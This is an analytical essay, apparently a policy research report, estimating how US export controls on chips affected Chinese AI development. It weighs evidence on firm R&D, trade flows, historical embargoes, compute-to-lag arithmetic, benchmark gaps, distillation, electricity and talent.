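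Other researchers found the opposite. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, also matched listed companies with similar unlisted ones and found that listing stimulated innovation. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that the R&D intensity of listed manufacturers rose by 16.58 percent in the following year. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports more patents and more R&D at publicly traded Chinese companies from 2017 to 2022. But Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, found a negative short-term effect on innovation at publicly traded companies from 2010 to 2017.

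Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison firms. Hayakawa and Yang found that productive companies and those with large subsidies were more likely to be listed. Such companies would probably have expanded their research faster than others anyway, so comparing them with ordinary companies makes listing look beneficial. Matching listed companies with similar unlisted ones reduces this problem, but Anwar and colleagues did this and still found an increase, so the choice of comparison firms cannot explain the whole disagreement.

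Another part is arithmetic. R&D intensity is R&D spending divided by a company's assets or sales, so it rises when the company shrinks if its R&D spending stays the same. If a company spends 10 million yuan on R&D and its assets fall from 100 million to 94 million, its R&D intensity rises from 10 to 10.6 percent although it does no more research. Hayakawa and Yang found that assets fell by about 6 percent after listing, while R&D spending did not change significantly. A fall of 6 percent is too small to explain a 16.58 percent rise in intensity, but a fall of 36 percent, as in Albertson and colleagues' sample, would be more than enough.

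The results also depend on whether patents are simply counted or weighted by quality. A company can respond to pressure, or to a subsidy that rewards patents, by filing many minor ones, which raises the count even if it invents nothing important. This may be why Cao and colleagues found a larger decline after adjusting for quality.

Subsidies complicate all these results. Hayakawa and Yang estimate that listed companies received about 23 percent more government money in the year of their listing. The increase went to companies whose licence applications BIS would deny by default, while companies whose applications it judged case by case built up inventories instead. An estimate for these companies therefore combines the harm from listing with the help from Beijing. It can show how the companies fared, but it can mislead about China as a whole. If the money would otherwise have gone to unlisted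 companies, some of the research at listed companies replaced research elsewhere.

Hayakawa and Yang's finding of no clear change in R&D spending seems the most credible, because they matched the companies and looked at the amount of money as well as the ratio. The published version, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), reaches the same conclusion. But they could have missed a real effect, because they followed companies for only about a year after listing and treated every company in a listed group as restricted, including subsidiaries that were not on the list.

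### Chips and machines after 2022

Trade statistics show the effects of the recent chip controls more directly. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses monthly exports from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It compares exports of restricted goods to China with exports of the same goods to other countries, and with exports of unrestricted chip-related goods to China. These comparisons filter out changes that affected a product everywhere, such as a global chip shortage, and changes that affected all chip-related trade with China.

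| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the US controls |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −21.6 percent |
| Chipmaking equipment from the United States | No significant change |
| Chipmaking equipment from the other six economies | +66.2 percent |
| – from the European Union | +139 percent |
| – from Japan | +65 percent |
| – from Taiwan | −37.7 percent |

The fall in American chip exports narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though another version of the calculation gives a clearer fall of 36 percent. Neither figure is a good measure of trade in AI chips, because TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan and many of them never appear in American export statistics. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by 25.8 percent, but these include many kinds of chip besides AI processors.

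Bonnet and colleagues interpret the rise in equipment exports as an unintended effect of the controls, because Chinese chipmakers turned to suppliers that Washington had not restricted. That probably explains part of the rise. But American equipment exports did not measurably fall, so Chinese chipmakers were buying more machines overall, not just replacing American machines with European ones. The increase became strong only after about eight months, when Japan and the Netherlands were preparing their own controls, so stockpiling probably contributed. China's expansion in older kinds of chips probably did too. When Bonnet and colleagues accounted for monthly changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, the estimated increase fell from 66 to about 37 percent.

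Customs codes also put simple and advanced machines in the same category, so a chipmaker that wanted one EUV machine but bought several older ones instead would appear in these statistics to have improved access.

### Effects that these comparisons miss

These studies measure patents, revenue, employees and shipments, not advanced AI. Nobody has yet used difference-in-differences to estimate how many AI chips a Chinese developer lost or how much worse its models became. Revenue is a poor substitute because a company could lose half its sales and still train a good model on chips it rents in Malaysia.

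The method is also badly suited to the question. Since October 2022 the chip controls have applied to every buyer in China, whether or not it is on the Entity List. If they reduced the compute of listed and unlisted developers equally, by a third, the study would find no effect. To measure the loss, economists would need similar developers that could still buy freely, but the obvious candidates are American companies, which may have received some of the chips that China didn't.

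Even the narrower Entity List studies have this problem. Cao and colleagues found that unlisted Chinese companies working in the same technologies as important listed ones also filed fewer patents. Some of their comparison firms were therefore probably hurt too, which would make the true loss at listed companies larger than 9.9 percent. However, Chinese companies filed slightly more patents in fields whose inventions the restricted fields rely on. These effects could partly cancel out across China, and adding up the results for listed companies would not give the national total.

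Evidence about replaceable goods may not apply to irreplaceable ones either. The importers in the 2007 study lost 55 percent of their supply of the restricted goods, so they still had the other 45 percent to use while they developed alternatives. SMIC has no other source of EUV machines, and no Chinese chipmaker has one, so SMIC can't be compared with a Chinese firm that does. A surge in Chinese lithography patents would show that engineers are trying hard, but an EUV machine has to work reliably for years before it affects the supply of AI chips.

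### Soviet copies of IBM computers

The Soviet bloc faced controls on computers for four decades. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions through CoCom, a committee that met in Paris. CoCom allowed exceptions, and in the 1970s the nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, obtained a computer from the American company Control Data. But in 1977 the Carter administration refused to let Control Data sell the Soviet Union a much more powerful machine for weather forecasting.

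Soviet engineers had designed capable computers, such as the BESM-6 of the late 1960s. By the end of 1969, however, the Soviet Union and its allies had decided to copy the design of IBM's System/360, largely because they wanted to use the software written for it. Their factories began to produce compatible machines in about 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360s in 1965. By then IBM was selling the next generation. Soviet agencies also bought Western computers illegally. In 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized several shipments of an American VAX computer on its way to the Soviet Union.

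This suggests that a large state can evade an embargo well enough to supply its scientists and armed forces, but still remain years behind. Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* that copying itself held the Soviet chip industry back, because engineers who wait for the next American product to copy can never get ahead. The embargo encouraged copying by making the originals hard to buy, but Soviet leaders also chose to copy when they could have invested more in their own designs.

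It is much harder to say how far behind the Soviet bloc would have been without CoCom. Soviet factories had little reason to improve their products, because customers had nowhere else to go. The car industry is a useful comparison, since the West was willing to sell it almost everything it needed. Fiat helped build a car factory at Togliatti, which opened in 1970 and was still making cars based on a 1966 Fiat when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Free access to IBM's computers might have helped Soviet scientists a great deal without producing a competitive Soviet computer industry.

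China's situation is very different from the Soviet Union's. Its AI companies compete fiercely with one another and sell their services abroad, and its electronics industry supplies much of the world. At least until the rule of November 2026, they could also rent American chips in other countries, while Soviet institutes had no practical way to rent computers abroad on a large scale. But a long delay would hurt Chinese AI developers more. A Soviet institute could do useful work for years on a copy of an old IBM machine, because the same programs still ran. A seven-year delay in 2026 would leave Chinese developers with chips from 2019, which predate the A100. The actual delay is shorter, judging by Huawei's best chip.

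### Chinese supercomputers after the 2015 ban

The ban on Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers resembles the AI chip controls more closely. In June 2013 Tianhe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology had built with Intel chips, became the fastest supercomputer in the world. It could perform about 34 quadrillion calculations a second. In February 2015 BIS put the university and three supercomputer centres on the Entity List because it believed they used such machines in work on nuclear explosives. The US government had already refused Intel a licence to supply more chips.

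Sixteen months later, China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which was almost three times as fast and used only processors of Chinese design. The ban can't have been the main cause, although many commentators concluded that it had backfired. Sixteen months is very little time to design a new processor, manufacture 40,960 of them and assemble them into a working machine. Chinese engineers had also built a smaller supercomputer with an earlier Sunway processor by 2011. TaihuLight would almost certainly have appeared without the ban.

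Tianhe-2 is a better test because its owners had planned to upgrade it with new Intel chips in 2015. After the ban, the university used its own accelerator chip, the Matrix-2000, alongside the machine's existing Intel processors. The upgraded machine did not enter the world ranking until June 2018. The ban seems to have delayed this one project by two or three years, after which a Chinese product replaced an American one. Some of the delay may have had other causes, since large supercomputers are often late.

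The Chinese machines were also weak at moving data to and from memory, which matters for AI. TaihuLight came first on the standard test of arithmetic speed, but when it was new it was slower than Tianhe-2 on a test that depends heavily on this. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to avoid the problem, and Chinese companies still struggle to make it.

China could replace Intel's chips in 2015 partly because governments had not yet restricted its access to chipmaking equipment as they have since 2022. TaihuLight's processors reportedly used 28-nanometre technology, which was no longer the most advanced even then, while Huawei's AI chips need 7-nanometre production lines. TaihuLight also needed only about 41,000 processors, once, and the state could pay whatever they cost, whereas Chinese AI companies want hundreds of thousands of better chips every year at a price that lets them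 compete. The 2015 ban covered only four institutions, and everyone else in China could still buy Intel's processors, so it didn't show whether Chinese industry could do without them.

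## How much better would Chinese models have been with more compute?

If Chinese firms had been free to buy foreign AI chips since 2022, their best models in late 2026 would probably have been one or two months more advanced than they were. This follows from the earlier estimate that China would have had about 1.3 to 1.5 times its actual compute. The controls probably had less effect on the quality of the best models than on how many users Chinese firms could serve and how many experiments they could run.

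### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

Analysts convert compute into time using effective compute, which is the compute a developer uses for a model multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. A developer can double it by using twice as many chips, or by finding methods that need half as much compute for the same result. Researchers call such improvements in methods algorithmic progress.

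Suppose that the leading developers' effective compute is C today and grows g-fold a year. A Chinese developer has C ÷ k, and its effective compute grows at the same rate. After t years it has C × gᵗ ÷ k, which equals the leaders' present level when gᵗ = k. Solving for t gives:

lag = ln k ÷ ln g years

If hardware grows fourfold a year and methods don't improve, g is 4. If methods also become six times as efficient each year, g is 4 × 6 = 24.

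| Compute ratio (k) | Lag if g = 4 | Lag if g = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (China's stock without the chip controls, compared with its actual stock) | 3.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 5 (the American stock compared with China's) | 14 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 9 months |

With g = 4, the formula gives the time China needs to get as much hardware as the leaders have now. With g = 24, it gives the time China needs to train an equally good model, which is the more useful number here. The delay that the controls cause doesn't depend on the size of the American lead. Losing a third of its compute adds 1.5 months to China's lag whether the United States has 5 or 50 times as much compute.

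Fourfold a year is slightly too high for hardware growth, since Emberson found that the world's stock of AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a ratio of 5 equals 16 months of hardware growth instead of 14. The lag in model quality barely changes, to 6.5 months, because the combined growth rate is about 20-fold a year (3.3 × 6).

The sixfold figure for methods comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). The paper puts many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. It then combines the scores with estimates of each model's training compute to separate the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. Epoch AI summarises the result as needing about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. An older estimate, which CSIS used in 2025, was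 threefold a year for methods and 4.6-fold for compute, or 13.8-fold together. At that rate, a ratio of 5 means a lag of about 7 months.

Algorithms may matter even more than Ho and colleagues found. On a logarithmic scale, a sixfold gain in methods accounts for 56 percent of a 24-fold gain in effective compute. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had assumed.

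That would change how analysts divide the gain between compute and algorithms. Suppose effective compute grew 24-fold in a year, and analysts believed that training compute had grown fourfold. They would attribute a sixfold gain to algorithms. If training compute had only doubled, algorithms would account for a twelvefold gain, or 78 percent of the total on a log scale. The lag formula would give the same answer in both cases, because it uses only the product of the two gains.

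A developer that follows others may also improve faster than the leaders. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. If hardware also grows fourfold a year, a fivefold gap in compute would mean a lag of only 3.5 to 4.6 months. A commenter on the post objected that the result depends on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match them with much less compute, but that is weak evidence of how fast the best methods were improving.

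The formula fails when the two sides grow at different rates, because the lag then changes every year. If the ratio widened from 5 to 17, as in Rhodium Group's strictest scenario for 2030, the lag would grow from 6 months to 11. The formula also holds only if a new method helps small training runs as much as large ones, which is often false. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the switch from older networks to the transformer made training 352 times as efficient at the compute budgets of 2023. At very small budgets, all algorithmic progress combined might make training only 20 times as efficient.

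Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. If the gain rises steadily with scale, the method helps the leader about 1.3 times as much as it helps a developer with a tenth of the compute, so that developer's real disadvantage is 13-fold. At g = 24, the extra factor of 1.3 adds only a month to the lag. The effect would be larger if many methods worked this way at once.

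### The measured gap

Most measurements cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best American models are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The measured lag also depends on the index. Kimi matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index but beat it on the one reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), where only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher.

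Other measurements put the lag higher:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026 for general ability, and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.
- In cybersecurity, the best open model scored where closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
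- Britain's AI Security Institute found a narrower cybersecurity gap in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*: 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025.
- *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

The difference between scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that open developers tune their models to well-known tests, so Raschka's estimate of a three-month lag is probably too favourable to them. American developers also have better models than the ones they sell. 凤凰网 describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last well ahead of the company's best public model. But some Chinese developers keep their models closed, and any closed model better than Kimi would make the Chinese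 lag shorter than the open-weight lag.

The formula gives six months for a ratio of 5, which is in the middle of these results. But this agreement may be a coincidence, because models are trained by companies, and the ratio between companies is larger than the ratio between countries. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). For a ratio of 10, the formula gives nine months.

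Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1, the model R1 imitated, took ten times as many. Yet by Raschka's count, R1 was only 130 days behind o1.

### Distillation, published research and rented chips

Chinese developers can save compute by learning from American models. The industry loosely uses "distillation" to mean training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) this way, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into smaller models.

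Distillation also has limits. R1 answered 71.5 percent of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Epoch AI concludes from this and similar cases that distillation can probably reduce the compute a developer needs several times over, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Developers also need a lot of their own compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

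If distillation divides the compute needed by d, the formula becomes ln (k ÷ d) ÷ ln g. With k = 10, d = 3 and g = 24, the lag falls from 8.7 months to 4.5, close to R1's lag. DeepSeek could have achieved the same reduction in compute with better methods of its own, so this does not show that it distilled o1.

Moonshot denies that it depends on copying and attributes the gains of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to its own architecture, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a column on a Chinese news site. The column treats K3.1 Pro as proof, because Moonshot released it after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. But Moonshot could have collected its data earlier or got around the defences. The column also notes that Chinese developers released only smaller, faster models and no flagships from late July until K3.1 Pro in October. The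 defences may have caused this gap, or developers may simply have been busy with their next models.

Published research also helps. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. But a developer that learns of a new method on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, so copying alone rarely closes the last few months of a gap. American developers can also copy from China, and Chinese companies publish more of their work. Sharing also lets Chinese companies do more with limited compute. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports the view that DeepSeek supplies strong base models which other Chinese companies then refine. Only one company has to pay for the most expensive stage, so comparing the budgets of individual companies exaggerates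 their disadvantage.

Chips rented abroad also kept the gap small. Without the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms rented, the American stock would have been 8 times theirs in spring 2026 instead of 5. At g = 24, this would have added about 1.8 months to the lag. The effect on some companies could have been much larger, since Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their best models mainly on rented chips.

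Distillation and published research would have existed without export controls too. They make the controls less effective at keeping China a few months behind, because they let a follower reach a known result with less compute. But no company can distil a model that does not exist yet, so more compute would have helped Chinese developers most if they had tried to take the lead.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek more efficient?

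Some critics of the controls argue that Chinese developers became more inventive because they had too few chips. On this view, they might have had more compute but worse methods without the controls.

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) made an early version of this case. It showed that Tencent had trained Hunyuan-Large, then a leading open model, on H20s, and argued that better software had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. Tencent divided the model into specialised parts and used only some of them for each piece of text, stored numbers in a less precise format, and spread the work efficiently over many chips. These methods clearly helped, but Google introduced the number format and Microsoft wrote the software that spread the work, and neither company was short of chips by Chinese standards. Tencent's model is good evidence that efficient methods can partly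 replace hardware, but not that a shortage of chips produces those methods.

DeepSeek is a stronger case, since some of its methods were new. CSIS reports that many of them suit chips with slow links, and American rules had imposed slow links on the H800. The controls therefore probably influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but it is less clear that they made the engineers more productive. By CSIS's account, DeepSeek's savings continued a years-old trend, and American companies had discovered some of the same methods without publishing them. Engineers might also have found something more useful if they hadn't had to spend time working around slow links.

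Nobody can compare DeepSeek before and after the first broad chip controls, because its parent company founded it in 2023, after they began. Without them, it would still have been short of compute, at least by OpenAI's standards, and so would still have had good reason to use compute efficiently. The controls explain only the extra efficiency that came from the extra scarcity. To make up for losing a third of its compute, a developer would need methods 1.5 times as efficient as those it would otherwise have had. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, that is 2.7 months of progress. Scarcity could conceivably have produced that much at one company, but American developers could then adopt whatever DeepSeek published.

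*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. The opposing argument is that algorithmic research needs compute, so more chips would have meant faster discovery. Barnett listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and estimated the compute used in the original experiments. Researchers could have developed about half of them on eight H100s. A quarter took almost no computation, though they often needed many chips at once for a short test.

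The compute used in these experiments was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the number of chips keeps rising too, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which is still a tiny part of China's stock of chips.

However, Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers on methods that worked. He points out that this leaves out failed attempts, which may have used far more compute, and much of the later testing at full scale. It also leaves out the unpublished methods of companies like OpenAI. To see why failures matter, suppose testing one idea takes 1,000 H100s for a month and one idea in 50 works. Each success then takes 50,000 chip-months on average. Although a laboratory with 10,000 research chips has more than enough for any single experiment, it would find a useful method only every five months, while one with 50,000 would find one every month.

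How companies use their compute suggests that these failures are worthwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models, according to Epoch AI, although they are short of it and can read everyone else's papers. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress. Both can be true if companies use compute to discover better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes this link, so in its model slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. The paper does not measure the link in China.

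A laboratory with few chips may also miss methods that work only at large scale, because a valuable idea can look worthless in a small test. Small laboratories can take more risks in one respect, because they lose less when a training run fails, and Epoch AI thinks this may have helped DeepSeek. But overall it thinks it more likely that laboratories with more compute find new methods faster, and that seems right. If losing a third of their compute had slowed Chinese developers' own algorithmic progress from sixfold to fivefold a year, after two years they would have needed 1.44 times as much compute to train an equally good model. That would have added 1.4 months to the lag, about as much as the direct loss of compute. Published research would have made up for some of this, so the chip controls probably still set the best Chinese models back by less than three months in total.

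### Training one model and serving millions of users

A country can train an excellent model with a small share of its chips. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, at roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second on each chip. At the same speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would take about 32,000 H100s three months. Those chips would be a little over 1 percent of the compute available to Chinese firms in spring 2026.

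RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains the continued success of Chinese models with the analogy of a company with few factories, which can still make one outstanding product but not many products, or many copies of one. The reasoning was sound, but RAND was a little too optimistic in expecting China to match American models in 2025. Epoch AI still found a three-month lag among open models that October.

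Losing compute affects serving users more than it affects training. Model quality rises with the logarithm of training compute, so China's models fell only weeks further behind when the country lost a third of its potential chips. But a company with a third less compute can produce a third fewer answers from the same model. The actual loss of serving capacity was smaller because China bought many H20s, which are better at serving users than at training. Much of China's data-centre capacity also reportedly stood idle, so a shortage of chips did not limit every company.

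RAND describes AI systems as virtual employees. By its 2025 estimate, the United States could employ about ten times as many as China, in work such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research. This difference would remain even if Chinese and American models were equally good, and benchmark scores would not measure it.

Training now uses much of the same capacity as serving, because in reinforcement learning a model has to write enormous numbers of answers before its developer can reward the good ones. The largest training runs could also grow beyond what China can easily assemble, and the controls would then start to affect even a single flagship model. RAND calculated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s would take about 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, with more electricity and harder engineering.

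### The testimony of Chinese executives

Chinese executives mostly say that they need more chips. According to AI Frontiers, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said several times that getting chips is his greatest challenge. Although he had an incentive to say so, because blaming Washington conveniently explains any weakness in his products and may win sympathy in Beijing, his earlier conduct supports him. His hedge fund bought 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and he said in 2023 that "we've always aimed to deploy as much computational power as possible."

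Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, said in 2025 that a shortage of advanced chips could slow the spread of AI by making it scarcer or more expensive. Tencent rents out compute, so it can use talk of scarcity to justify high prices. But his remark is about serving customers, which is also where the effect should be largest according to the arithmetic.

Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening. This is more credible than a complaint about American policy because an executive who sells Chinese models has little commercial reason to call them inferior, but it could still be a bid for state support. In a text carried by PodRocket, the American researcher Nathan Lambert, who has spoken to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, calls them "heavily resource limited". He has less reason to exaggerate, but much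 of what he knows comes from the laboratories themselves.

Moonshot gives the most specific forecast. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that the company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. Moonshot would benefit if this forecast persuaded Washington to soften the new remote-access rule, or Beijing to let in more H200s.

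The forecast would mean a much larger lag than the formula gives. Between releases, a company's lag grows by a day every day. If Moonshot launches each model two months behind, its average lag is five months over a six-month cycle and eight months over a twelve-month cycle. The lag for China as a whole would grow less, because other companies release models in between, but most of them rent chips too. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Existing rentals can continue until mid-February 2027, so Chinese companies will probably not release flagship models trained entirely under the new rule before the middle of that year.

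## Would talent, energy or money have become the limit instead?

Without export controls, China would have had perhaps 1.4 million more H100-equivalents by spring 2026, but Chinese firms would have needed enough electricity, skilled people and money to use them. Electricity would have been plentiful, and there would probably have been enough skilled people. Money might have run short if China had wanted many more chips than that.

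### Binding constraints

Economists call the input that limits output the binding constraint. Suppose an AI project needs 10,000 chips, 15 megawatts of electricity and 50 engineers. A company with 20,000 chips, 45 megawatts and 200 engineers has enough chips for two projects, enough electricity for three and enough engineers for four. It can run only two, so chips are the binding constraint. If it doubles its chips, it can run three, but electricity then becomes the binding constraint and more chips would not let it run a fourth.

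That example assumes that the inputs must be used in fixed proportions. If they can partly replace one another, extra chips always help somewhat. In a common model, output is proportional to the square root of the number of chips when other inputs stay the same, so each doubling of chips multiplies output by about 1.4.

| Chips | Projects with fixed proportions | Projects if inputs substitute |
|---|---|---|
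| 20,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 40,000 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 80,000 | 3 | 4 |

The choice between the two models matters a good deal when estimating what would have happened without controls. Suppose free sales had given China 1.5 times its actual compute. Under the fixed-proportions model, it could have done 1.5 times as much AI work if it had plenty of everything else, but only 1.1 times as much if it had only 10 percent more electricity available. Under the substitution model, with no increase in the other inputs, it could have done √1.5, or about 1.2, times as much.

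AI developers need chips and electricity in nearly fixed proportions, because chips can't run without power. Researchers and chips can partly replace each other, because better methods reduce the compute needed. Money buys all of these inputs.

Prices help show which input is the limit, because buyers will pay far more than usual for what they lack. Chinese buyers were paying triple for H200 servers by October 2026, while most of the country's coal power plants run well under half the time.

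### Energy

China used 10,368 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, puts generation by large American power plants at 4,429 terawatt-hours, less than half as much. *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that China now generates more electricity than the United States, the European Union and India combined.

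| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity added in 2025 | 543 gigawatts | 53 gigawatts |
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | 28 gigawatts | 52 gigawatts |
| Forecast data-centre capacity, 2030 | 67 gigawatts | 100 gigawatts |

The figures for added capacity come from The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026) and EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). These figures somewhat exaggerate China's advantage, because 434 of its 543 gigawatts were solar or wind, which on average produce much less than their rated capacity. But the American figure includes about 15 gigawatts of batteries, which don't generate electricity. American developers planned to add 86 gigawatts in 2026, including many batteries.

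China has begun adding power capacity a little more slowly. Its total rose by 270 gigawatts in the first ten months of 2026, from 3,890 gigawatts (pv magazine, *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025*, 2026) to 4,160 gigawatts (the state news site 新华网, *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦*, 2026).

To see how much power extra chips would need, take xAI's Colossus, the largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025. It had 200,000 H100-class chips and required about 300 megawatts, as Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so:

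2,000,000 chips × 1.5 kilowatts = 3 gigawatts

The chips would need about 3 gigawatts of power, and China added 181 times that much generating capacity in 2025. Even if the new plants produced only 15 percent of their rated capacity on average, they would supply about 81 gigawatts, 27 times what the chips need. Running the chips all year would take 26 terawatt-hours, a quarter of one percent of China's electricity consumption, which grows by that much about every three weeks.

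The chips would also need data centres with enough cooling and a strong enough grid connection. Three gigawatts is about a ninth of China's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and less than half of what the International Energy Agency expects the country to add in an average year until 2030. A single cluster of a million chips would be harder, since it would need 1.5 gigawatts in one place.

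With access to Nvidia's chips, China would have needed less electricity per calculation. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Huawei's leading server system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power. Rhodium Group projects that China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, more than twice the American figure. If those data centres used Chinese chips as inefficient as today's, they would do only as much work as 110 gigawatts of data centres using Nvidia's.

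China seems to have spare generating capacity, though national totals can hide local shortages. Its peak demand reached a record 1,551 gigawatts in July 2026, against a capacity of 4,040 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026). Part of that margin is solar power, which is unavailable at night, so the coal plants are a more useful reserve because they can run at any hour.

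American developers have more trouble getting power than Chinese ones. Rhodium Group points to long waits for grid connections, equipment backlogs and slow permits. In 2024 the utility Dominion told developers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centres, that big new sites could wait up to seven years for a connection. Electricity is therefore much more likely to limit American compute than Chinese compute.

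### Talent

China trains a large share of the world's leading AI researchers, and the United States employs many of them. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which more than two thirds of the top-tier researchers working in the United States trained abroad. It also reports that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born.

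China was already keeping more of its researchers before the first broad chip controls in October 2022. MacroPolo counted researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The share of top-tier researchers working in China rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent. Researchers submitted the 2022 papers months before the controls, so the controls can't have caused the rise. The figures stop at 2022, so they don't show whether the rise has since slowed.

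DeepSeek is a leading laboratory with mostly home-grown staff. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on its papers. They found in 2025 that more than half had never studied or worked outside China, and that about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek's record shows that a Chinese laboratory can get close to the best American models without recruiting most of its staff from abroad, though one unusually successful company can't represent the whole country.

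China would probably have kept or attracted more researchers if it had had more chips. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the talent gap with the United States came from the compute gap. According to Rhodium Group, researchers at a laboratory with few chips learn less because they run fewer experiments, and ambitious researchers prefer to work where compute is plentiful. Liang had a reason to stress compute because his investors would be paying for it, but the explanation is plausible. Pay, family, visas and politics also affect where people work, and nobody has measured how much chips matter compared with these factors.

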